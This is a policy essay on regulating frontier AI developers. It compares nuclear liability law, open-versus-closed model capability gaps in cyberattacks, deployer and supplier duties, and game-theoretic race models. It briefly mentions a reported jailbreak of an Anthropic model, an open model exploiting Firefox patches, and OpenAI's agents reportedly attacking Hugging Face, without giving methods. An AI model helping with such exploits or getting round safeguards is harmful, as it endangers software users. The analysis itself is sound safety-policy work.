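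Nuclear law goes further and assigns liability to one party in advance. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is generally the only party liable to the victims of an accident, an arrangement lawyers call *channelling*. Victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless, and they cannot ordinarily sue the company that built the reactor. In return, national law usually caps the operator's liability and requires it to hold insurance. The American system, which dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, achieves a similar result by using operator-funded insurance to pay claims against whichever company is at fault. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes an AI version, in which developers of frontier models would bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophic accidents,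 backed by compulsory insurance.

Nuclear law channels liability to the company that runs a reactor and protects the company that designed it. A developer that serves a model from its own machines both designs and runs it, so the precedent fits reasonably well. It fits open-weight models less well, because the closest equivalent of the reactor's operator is whoever runs a copy, and following the precedent closely would protect the developer. A reactor also stays in one place under a known licence holder, whereas thousands of people can run copies of an open-weight model without telling anyone.

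Even people who agree on whom to regulate disagree about whether compliance should protect developers from lawsuits. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that frontier developers could opt in to certification by government-authorised private bodies in exchange for protection from tort claims (ordinary lawsuits for damages) over customers' misuse of their models. Ramakrishnan, his co-author on company-based regulation, disagrees with him about how far regulation should displace such lawsuits. ARI's blueprint would give developers no immunity for compliance. Ball's exchange makes sense if developers can do little about misuse at a reasonable cost, but if they can do a lot, the protection removes one of their reasons to try.

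Clear responsibility is also a poor reason for leaving small developers out. A company can pay damages only up to what it has, so the threat of damages for a $1 billion disaster deters a company with $50 million much less than it deters Google. If such a company can train a dangerous model, the law needs another way to make it careful, such as compulsory insurance or a safety duty that applies before anything goes wrong.

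## How much risk lies outside those few, and would wider duties reach it?

The case for wider safety duties begins with how quickly dangerous capabilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them. A developer bound by the law may test and safeguard a model that can plan cyberattacks, but months later an exempt developer may publish the weights of one that is nearly as capable. Nobody can then withdraw that model, monitor its use or cut off a customer. If the delay is short, a law that binds five companies controls the danger only briefly, and the public's safety then depends on what everyone else chooses to do.

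Supporters of wider duties also have to show that those duties would reach the developers and users who pose that risk, which is harder than showing that risk extends beyond a few frontier developers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the delay by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This split only roughly matches the one between uncovered and covered developers, since OpenAI and Google have also published weights and an uncovered company can keep its weights private. But many of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, over which American regulators have little power. The delay between closed and open models is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long only the covered developers have a capability.

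Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This standard was generous to open models, because one counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of many recalculations from resampled data. When the researchers required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

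Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, which never enter the index. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the general gap has widened slightly.

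*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyberattacks specifically. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. It also had the models try to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in a 32-step attack that it thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks. On the network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap was six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

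The network result is the weaker half of that estimate, because it comes from only a few simulated networks, none of which had defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. However, the institute probably underestimated the open models a little, because it did not tune them for its tasks. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier of February 2026. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen, and it warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October, that puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber. The two organisations use different tests, so it is hard to say whether the cyber gap is still narrowing.

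The FRONTIER Act's provisional and final emergency orders could together keep a dangerous model out of use for 135 days, or about four and a half months, before the government needed a new finding. If open models lag by only a few months, as these estimates suggest, one of similar ability could appear at about the time the orders ran out.

This lag of some months is still useful. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. The lag starts when the closed model is released, and its developer may have used the model internally for some time before that. Duties on the few covered developers apply both during that internal use and during the lag.

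### How cheaper training moves the line

Open models catch up partly because developers keep finding ways to produce the same capability with fewer operations. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 after

t = log 10 / log g years.

| Improvement per year | Time until 10^26 becomes 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
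| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years |

Epoch AI's data allow a rough check on which row is realistic. By its estimate, OpenAI trained the GPT-4 of March 2023 with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher 21 months later with 3.3 × 10^24, less than a sixth as many. The operations needed therefore fell by a little under threefold a year, and the true rate for this pair should be higher, since DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. Other pairs suggest a much faster rate. DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 equalled Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was only three months older, with about an eighth of the operations. But two companies can differ in efficiency on the same day, so part of that difference isn't progress over time. The threefold row is the safest of the three, though the faster ones are possible.

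Far more organisations can afford a training run of 10^25 operations than one of 10^26. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the larger run costs about $139 million and the smaller one about $14 million. Cheaper chips would lower both costs.

Some capable models already fall below every compute threshold in force. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the American threshold and also below the European one. Yet K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4, which xAI had released less than seven months earlier. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations but labels that figure speculative, so the exact ratio of the two models' compute is unreliable. A developer can also design a model to stay under a threshold, but nothing suggests that Moonshot needed to.

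A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass whatever compute threshold legislators write today. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary companies will pass it too, and regulators could spend their time on models that are no longer unusual. So the number of companies above 10^26 may grow while some of the risk moves below it.

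### The summer of 2026

Two events in June and July 2026 showed how differently a government stands towards a closed model and an open one.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public model, built on Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity system. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, Fortune (2026) reported. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that night.

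According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

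The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security problems itself, help write standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. By 21 August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) treated it as one of the leading open models, capable of much of the coding and agentic work that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

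The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested K3 together before the date set for releasing its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was well below the American frontier but ahead of GLM-5.2. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

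For an ordinary attacker, K3 was probably closer to the frontier than these scores imply. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public can't do, to measure those models' full capabilities. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. An attacker with no special access would therefore get help from K3 that the stronger American models might refuse to give.

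The US government could make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours because they ran on machines the company controlled. No order to Moonshot can withdraw K3 once people have downloaded its weights. These events do not show that restricting Anthropic helped Moonshot. The suspension lasted 18 days and ended 16 days before K3 came out, and Moonshot had almost certainly done most of K3's training before the suspension began. The directive was also not a safety duty of the kind in the FRONTIER Act or the state laws, so it provides little evidence of how those duties would work.

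### When one developer is enough

Whether covering most developers removes most of the risk depends on how the harm happens.

Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, and that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If a law covers seven of the ten and cuts the chance for each of them to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 20%. Covering all ten would bring it to about 10%. Each additional developer covered lowers the risk, and covering the riskiest ones first lowers it most. Accidents during training and testing, like the one at Hugging Face, fit this pattern fairly well.

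The risk of deliberate misuse may not be concentrated in a few developers, because an attacker needs only one model and can choose which. If nine developers guard their models well and the tenth publishes a model capable enough for the attack, an informed attacker will use the tenth, and the safeguards on the other nine won't prevent the attack. Economists call this a *weakest-link* problem. Jack Hirshleifer gave the standard illustration in 1983, with an imaginary island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods.

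Duties on covered developers protect everyone as long as only those developers have models "capable enough" for a given attack. That stops being true when the first uncovered developer releases such a model. The capability needed depends on the attack, so it doesn't help much if closed models have advanced further by then, unless defenders have used them to fix the vulnerability.

GLM-5.3 has already come close to such a level for one kind of attack. Programmers publish security fixes for the Firefox browser in its open source code before the update reaches users. In a test that Epoch AI reported on 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Catastrophic harm, as the bills define it, would take much more than a browser exploit. But GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model that anyone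 can download and run, and duties on five American companies do not cover it.

Taken strictly, the weakest-link argument also counts against modestly widening safety duties. Extending them from five developers to 500 does nothing to stop a determined attacker if the 501st publishes a suitable model from abroad. But some attackers don't know which model is the least guarded, or lack the skill to run one, and will give up if the popular services refuse them. Partial coverage therefore still prevents some misuse, though less as good open models become easier to use.

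Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that covering the largest companies may not be enough once dangerous capabilities spread. That is a reason to look for ways to supplement concentrated duties, but the supplement need not be the same duties for more developers.

### Light duties on every developer

The cheapest way to cover more developers is to give everyone who develops a general-purpose model a few light duties, such as registration, basic documentation and incident reports. The EU comes closest with the documentation duties in its AI Act, and the European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 training operations as an indication that those duties apply to a model. Kimi K2.5 used more than fifty times that many, but fewer than the threshold for the heavier safety duties. The Act exempts open-source models from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so some of the models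 that are hardest to control have the fewest duties.

Paperwork doesn't directly change what a model can do, but a government can use it to learn who is training which models, which is useful if the government can act on the information. It may have little time to do so. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights, but neither had the power to delay the release of the weights.

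A duty to give notice before publishing weights would suit this situation better than a general transparency report. The developer would hand over the model some weeks in advance and the government would test it, so a small company would pay little. Most models would pass. If one could help with a serious attack, officials would know before its weights were published. The duty would need a power to delay publication in rare cases, and legislators would have to say what level of danger justifies using it.

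The United States has not taken this approach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models has so far left out open-source ones. Part of the reluctance to include them comes from the benefits of openness. The same article notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

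Jurisdiction is a larger obstacle, because the companies behind K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's models are in China. A US law could forbid them to serve American customers without giving notice, but it could not stop them from publishing model weights that Americans then download. Universal duties in one country would bind many small domestic developers whose models trail far behind the frontier, but not foreign developers with more capable models. To reach the Chinese developers, the United States would need China to impose similar duties.

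### Duties on the businesses that use AI

Extending duties to deployers brings in far more companies. Texas's HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments from business users, never took effect, so nobody has measured its cost. But small duties add up across a whole economy. To take invented figures, if 10,000 businesses must each write a $10,000 impact assessment every year, the annual total is $100 million, the same as five frontier developers paying $20 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would also lose revenue, because customers who face more paperwork buy less AI.

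Texas dropped the approach. In March 2025 the bill's author introduced a replacement, HB 149, which became law that June. It mainly prohibits a short list of deliberate misuses and leaves out most of the risk plans and assessments for private businesses.

Colorado adopted wider duties in its AI Act of 2024 but later replaced them with a narrower law. The 2024 Act aimed to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, homes and medical treatment, and required notices, disclosures and measures to reduce risk. Governor Jared Polis warned when he signed it that it created a "complex compliance regime", and he soon formed a working group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

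Industry lobbied hard against the Act, and xAI sued in federal court to block it. The state's attorney general then agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the request. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the repeal as part of a wider reaction against AI regulation, which included federal pressure on the states and a European agreement to delay parts of the EU's Act. The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the state senate by 34 votes to 1 and the house by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect on 30 June, so the 2024 Act never came into force (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

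Colorado still regulates deployers. From January 2027, a business that lets software materially influence such a decision must tell the person affected. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the person can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider. Developers must give deployers documentation on what the system is for and where it fails. The new law drops the old one's requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments but, as Alston & Bird point out, it also drops the exemption for small deployers.

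The law's supporters see those remaining duties as the ones that matter to the public. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the sponsors argue that people who lose a job or a home through an automated decision deserve to know the criteria and to have mistakes corrected. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association both testified in favour. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists Consumer Reports, the research institute Data & Society, a communications workers' union and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce among those who asked for amendments.

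Colorado is expected to spend very little on enforcing the new law. The Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) put the first year's appropriation at $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post. That budget fits a state that acts mainly on complaints, and it could not pay for examining thousands of deployers the way a bank supervisor examines a bank.

Colorado's experience is only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, because the Act dealt with discrimination. It does suggest that broad duties survive politically when they are light, and that heavy ones may be dropped before anyone learns whether they work. Duties on deployers also have a more basic weakness, which is that an attacker who downloads an open-weight model is the deployer and will ignore them. In at least one formal model, safety rules that bind only deployers make the final product less safe.

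Wider duties make more sense for accidents in which the user's choices create the danger. If an electricity company connects an AI agent to the controls of its network, the developer may not know about it. Only the electricity company can limit what the agent can control, keep a person in charge of the important switches and test what happens when the agent fails. A legislature could impose duties like these on the few thousand organisations that run critical systems and exempt shops and law firms.

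### Duties on suppliers that everyone needs

A government can also regulate a supplier that many developers or attackers must use. This is attractive because the supplier's duty applies whichever model is involved, even if the model's developer is foreign or not covered by the rules for developers.

Cloud companies are the usual candidate for wider duties. Few developers own enough chips for a very large training run, so many rent them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report when one of them trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Such a rule lets the government learn about a model before it exists, and it puts the work on a few large firms that already keep detailed records of their customers' use.

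It works best for very large runs. On the chips assumed earlier, 10^26 operations would take 10,000 of them about 290 days, which is hard to overlook. At 10^25, the same chips would finish in 29 days, and a customer could divide the work among several providers. Developers that have their own data centres or rent abroad are not covered at all.

Duties on cloud providers are much weaker against people who only run a model. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. A provider cannot identify an attacker from the size of a $46 bill, so it would have to inspect what its customers are doing, which would expose other customers' private work. An attacker with a few suitable machines could also avoid the cloud.

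For biological weapons, the better place to intervene is the supply of DNA. A model can help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person still needs the DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening works equally well whether the advice came from Claude, Kimi K3 or a textbook.

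In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. An executive order of May 2025 called for revising or replacing it. A condition on research grants doesn't bind private buyers or companies that sell only to them, so a legal duty on every seller would cover more. That duty would still have gaps, because customers can split an order among several companies, laboratories can buy machines that make short stretches of DNA in-house, and AI tools can redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. The weakest-link condition also applies here, since an attacker may need only one seller that doesn't screen. But there are far fewer DNA companies than people who can download a model, and the companies have to ship a physical product.

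Cyberattacks involve no equivalent delivery. The closest thing to a chokepoint is the maker of the software under attack, which can remove a flaw for all its users at once. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the fixes already existed, and the danger came from the delay between publishing their code and getting the update to users. Requiring makers of widely used software to shorten that delay would protect users from attackers with any model, open or closed.

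## Does binding a few developers make the others safer?

A developer outside the rules might behave differently when the law binds its rivals, which the arithmetic so far does not account for. It might copy their safety practices, or it might treat their caution as a chance to overtake them. The frontier laws are too new to show which happens more often, so the debate relies heavily on formal models. One especially relevant model describes developers racing each other, and another describes a developer and a deployer building a product together.

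### A race between two developers

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates pairs of developers racing to finish a valuable AI technology. The race takes W rounds of development. Each developer plays either SAFE, following safety precautions, or UNSAFE, ignoring them. SAFE costs c per round and moves the developer forward at a speed of 1, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a prize B, which is split if they tie.

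Along the way the two developers share b per round from selling intermediate products, in proportion to their speeds. An UNSAFE developer runs two risks. With probability p_fo, customers find out and buy nothing from it in that round. With probability p_r, a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. Each developer sticks to one way of working for the whole race, so four average payoffs per round describe the game:

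- SAFE against SAFE: B/(2W) + b/2 − c
- SAFE against UNSAFE: (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c
- UNSAFE against SAFE: (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1)]
- UNSAFE against UNSAFE: (1 − p_r) × [sB/(2W) + (1 − p_fo²) × b/2]

The prize terms for UNSAFE contain s because an UNSAFE developer finishes faster, in W/s rounds, so its prize per round is larger. A SAFE developer gets none of the prize against an UNSAFE rival because it always finishes second.

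One set of values from the simulations is c = 1, b = 4, B = 10,000, W = 100 and s = 1.5, with a 50% chance of detection and a 50% chance of disaster. A developer then earns the following per round:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays SAFE | 51 | 1.8 |
| Developer plays UNSAFE | 75.6 | 38.25 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by playing UNSAFE whatever its rival does, so both play it and earn 38.25 each, although they would have earned 51 each if both had been careful.

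The dilemma arises only for some levels of risk. When the race is short, the prize matters so much more than b and c that both can be left out. Two SAFE developers then earn more than two UNSAFE ones if

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to play either way, however, prefers SAFE only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Han, Pereira and colleagues showed in *To regulate or not* (2019) that this second condition also predicts which practice will take over in a population where everyone competes with everyone else and copies whoever is doing better. At s = 1.5 the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers become careful without a law. Between the boundaries, in what the paper calls the dilemma zone, they would be better off if everyone were careful, but UNSAFE spreads anyway.

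When the chance of disaster is below 0.33, UNSAFE counts as the better outcome for everyone. Legislators should be wary of that conclusion because it includes only the developers' own gains and losses. Han and colleagues got similar results when a disaster also hurt the other developers, but they still left out people outside the race. A 20% chance of disaster is well below the threshold, yet the public would hardly accept it if the disaster were a pandemic.

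### Binding one of the two

Suppose a law requires one developer to play SAFE but not the other. The bound developer's payoff falls from 38.25 to 1.8. The unbound developer earns 75.6 by playing UNSAFE and would earn 51 by playing SAFE, so it stays UNSAFE. A developer that ignored safety still wins the race, and it still has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Together the two developers earn 77.4, slightly more than the 76.5 they earned without the law and far less than the 102 they would earn if it covered both.

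Binding more of the unbound developer's rivals gives it a stronger incentive to play UNSAFE. If six developers compete for the same prize and the law binds five, the sixth would get only a sixth of the prize, about 17 per round, by being careful. It can expect about 75 by playing UNSAFE, because it then wins alone.

These results depend heavily on the winner taking the whole prize. If ignoring safety made a developer only 5% faster instead of 50%, it would still earn about 53 per round against a SAFE rival, compared with 51 for playing SAFE. In real AI markets, though, a company whose model comes out three weeks later still finds customers. The more a second-placed developer can earn, the less reason its rival has to ignore safety.

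Detection has almost no effect in this example because a developer that is caught loses only that round's sales. Even certain detection would lower the UNSAFE payoff only from 75.6 to 75. A legal penalty averaging more than 24.6 per round would make the UNSAFE developer switch to SAFE, but imposing it would mean extending the law to the second developer.

Binding a single developer does work in one range of risk. With the same payoffs, an unbound developer facing a SAFE rival prefers SAFE once the chance of disaster exceeds about 66%. At 70%, for instance, UNSAFE earns it 45.4, less than the 51 it gets from SAFE. Two unbound developers could still both play UNSAFE at that level, because neither wants to be the only careful one. A law that binds one of them removes the other's reason to be careless. So a duty on one developer can change the other's behaviour if the other already believes its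 own risk of ruin is that high, which is a demanding condition to rely on.

### How safety could spread through a network

The picture changes when many developers compete and watch one another. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 1,000 developers on a *scale-free* network, in which most have only a few rivals and a small number, called hubs, have very many. The average developer had four. Each one plays the race against all its direct rivals and adds up the payoffs. Then a randomly chosen developer A compares its total, f_A, with the total f_B of a randomly chosen rival B, and copies B's way of working with probability

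1 / (1 + e^(f_A − f_B)).

A almost certainly copies B if B earns much more, and almost certainly doesn't if B earns much less. Nobody in the simulation looks ahead or works out the best response.

Adding up the payoffs gives hubs a great deal of influence. Suppose a hub has 40 rivals, and an UNSAFE developer next to it has four, all SAFE. The small developer earns 4 × 75.6, or 302.4, the most it can. If the hub and half its rivals are SAFE, the hub earns 20 × 51 + 20 × 1.8, or 1,056, and the small developer copies it. With only five SAFE rivals out of 40, the hub would still earn more than the small developer, at 318.

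As rivals copy a SAFE hub and become SAFE themselves, the hub's payoff rises towards 40 × 51, or 2,040. An UNSAFE hub of the same size can initially get up to 3,024 if its rivals are SAFE, but as they copy it, its payoff falls towards 40 × 38.25, or 1,530. If the two hubs compete with each other, the UNSAFE one will eventually see that the SAFE one has the higher payoff.

A legal duty matters most early on. A SAFE hub whose rivals are all UNSAFE earns only 72 and would normally copy one of them and become UNSAFE. A hub legally required to stay SAFE cannot switch, so others can still copy it when some of its rivals change.

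Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by fixing developers permanently at SAFE, starting with the best connected. At the 50% disaster risk used above, safety among all developers rose sharply as they fixed the hubs, then rose less and soon levelled off as they moved on to developers with a moderate number of rivals. Safety did not rise as sharply when they bound the same tenth of developers in the opposite order, leaving the largest hubs until last. In a population where everyone competed with everyone else, binding a tenth of developers had very little effect on the rest. Binding a few developers therefore spreads safety only if those few are unusually well connected.

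In these simulations, binding only the hubs achieves most of the safety benefit of binding every developer, at a fraction of the cost. This seems to support a law that covers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which are plausibly the hubs of the AI industry.

### Where the network result breaks down

Hubs are influential almost entirely because each developer's payoffs are added up across its rivals. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of rivals, the networks behaved much like those in which every developer has the same number of rivals, and most of the benefit disappeared. In the example above, the hub's 1,056 becomes 26.4 per rival, while the small UNSAFE developer earns 75.6, so it has no reason to copy the hub.

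Whether it is more realistic to add up the payoffs or divide them depends on what a link represents. Adding them up means that a developer with 40 rivals runs 40 separate races and can win 40 prizes. That makes some sense for a company such as Google, which competes in search, office software, phones and cloud computing. It makes less sense for a single race to build the most capable general-purpose model, where more rivals mean more competition for the same prize. Dividing the payoffs seems more realistic for the frontier race, and that version offers much less support for binding only a few developers.

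The simulated developers also copy a hub's safety practices because the hub is rich, whatever the source of its wealth. A real start-up would know that Google earns most of its income from advertising and follows its safety rules because the law requires it to. The start-up might copy Google's training methods and ignore its risk framework.

The simulations also keep the network fixed, so a bound developer cannot relocate or keep its product out of a market, its customers cannot move to a less careful rival, and no new developers can enter. They therefore can't show whether strict duties would push activity beyond the law's reach, which legislators need to know.

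In long races, the risk is instead that binding one developer makes the others too cautious. If W is a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and developers care mainly about everyday sales. With a detection rate of 60% and a disaster risk of 10%, both used in the simulations, two UNSAFE developers would earn about 1.16 each per round and two SAFE ones about 1.0. SAFE still spreads more easily, because a SAFE developer gains whenever customers reject an UNSAFE rival. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that fixing only the best connected of the 1,000 developers at SAFE was usually enough to make everyone SAFE. By their measure, this stifles useful innovation and reduces developers' earnings by about 13% of what they could have been. As before, the measure leaves out harm to everyone else, so the result is more convincing for products that can embarrass a company than for ones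 that can cause a catastrophe.

One response is to let developers choose whether to be covered. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares two ways of punishing UNSAFE developers in the short race. Punishing all of them reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it also discourages risk-taking when the risk is low and developers would be better off taking it. Punishing only developers that break a voluntary safety commitment also reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, without discouraging low-risk development. Such a rule would cover developers based on what they promised instead of their size, although a real company can avoid punishment by promising less.

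### How people play the race

Laboratory experiments offer a partial check on both the assumption that rivals calculate and the assumption that they imitate. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeats a race experiment, originally run with people, using language models as the players, and describes the rules. Two players choose Safe or Unsafe in each round without seeing the other's current choice. Safe moves a player forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earns more in every round. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The player in front wins 100 but may lose everything, with a probability that depends on how often that player chose Unsafe. For a player who never chose Safe, the probability is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

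In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the human players did not clearly behave differently when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%. Their rival affected their choices more. Players tended to respond to their rival's previous move, and those who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often.

If real developers behaved like this, binding one of two rivals might help more than the payoff table suggests. The unbound player would see its rival choose Safe every time and would rarely be behind, and both conditions would make it less likely to choose Unsafe. But the experiment did not force anyone to play Safe, and Pham and colleagues call the findings about past moves and position exploratory. People might also respond differently to a rival who has to play Safe than to one who chooses to. Researchers could test the policy by telling one player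 in advance that the other can only choose Safe.

### When one company builds on another's model

A deployer depends on the developer whose model it uses, and both earn money from the same product, so the two are not racing each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this relationship as a game between a *generalist* (roughly, the developer), who makes a general-purpose model, and a *specialist* (roughly, the deployer), who adapts it for a particular use.

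In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters. The generalist moves first and brings the model to a safety level β₀. The specialist then raises it to β₁, the safety of the finished product. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety. The generalist receives a share δ of that revenue, and the specialist receives the rest. The cost of safety work rises with its square, so each extra unit costs more than the last. With c₀ and c₁ setting the two companies' costs, their profits are

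generalist: δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either company. If a company cannot make a profit while meeting its floor, it abandons the product, and neither company earns anything.

Suppose r = 4, both costs are 1, and the companies have already signed a contract to split revenue equally. The specialist earns 2 for each unit of safety it adds, so it stops at (1 − δ) × r / (2c₁) = 1 unit, where the cost of adding one more unit reaches 2. The generalist knows the specialist will add that unit whatever happens. It also earns 2 per unit and has the same costs, so it provides 1 unit too. The finished product has a safety level of 2, and each company earns a profit of 3.

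Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of at least 1.6 from the specialist and nothing from the generalist. The product already exceeds this level, but the rule lets the generalist leave all the safety work to the specialist, which must then do 1.6 units. The specialist will agree because it still makes a profit of 3.2 − 2.56, or 0.64. The generalist collects half of the revenue, 3.2, and pays no costs. This is more than its earlier profit of 3, so it stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

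Without the law, if the generalist had provided nothing, the specialist would have stopped at 1 unit and the generalist would have earned only 2. The floor makes it profitable for the generalist to provide nothing, because it guarantees that someone else will do the work.

In the same calculation, a floor below 1.5 changes nothing, because the generalist would earn less than 3 by relying on it. A floor between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe than it would be with no law. A floor above 2 makes it safer, although the specialist then earns nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor below the unregulated level makes the product less safe whenever the two companies share the revenue in fixed proportions and neither takes all of it.

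### Floors for one company or both

The results for several different rules, using the same numbers, are as follows.

| Rule | Generalist's safety work | Safety of finished product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor of 1.6 for the specialist | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Floor of 3 for the specialist | 0.55 | 3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Floor of 1.2 for the generalist | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
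| Floors of 1.2 for the generalist and 2.4 for the specialist | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A safety floor for the generalist alone makes the product safer here. The specialist still adds its usual unit of safety, so the customer gets every extra unit the generalist adds. The generalist bears the whole cost, and if the floor rises above about 2.7, it loses money and abandons the product.

Setting floors for both companies gives the best result among the milder rules. Safety rises to 2.4, and both companies earn more than without a law. The companies could have agreed to this privately, but once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by breaking the agreement and adding only 1 unit. The law makes each company's promise believable to the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

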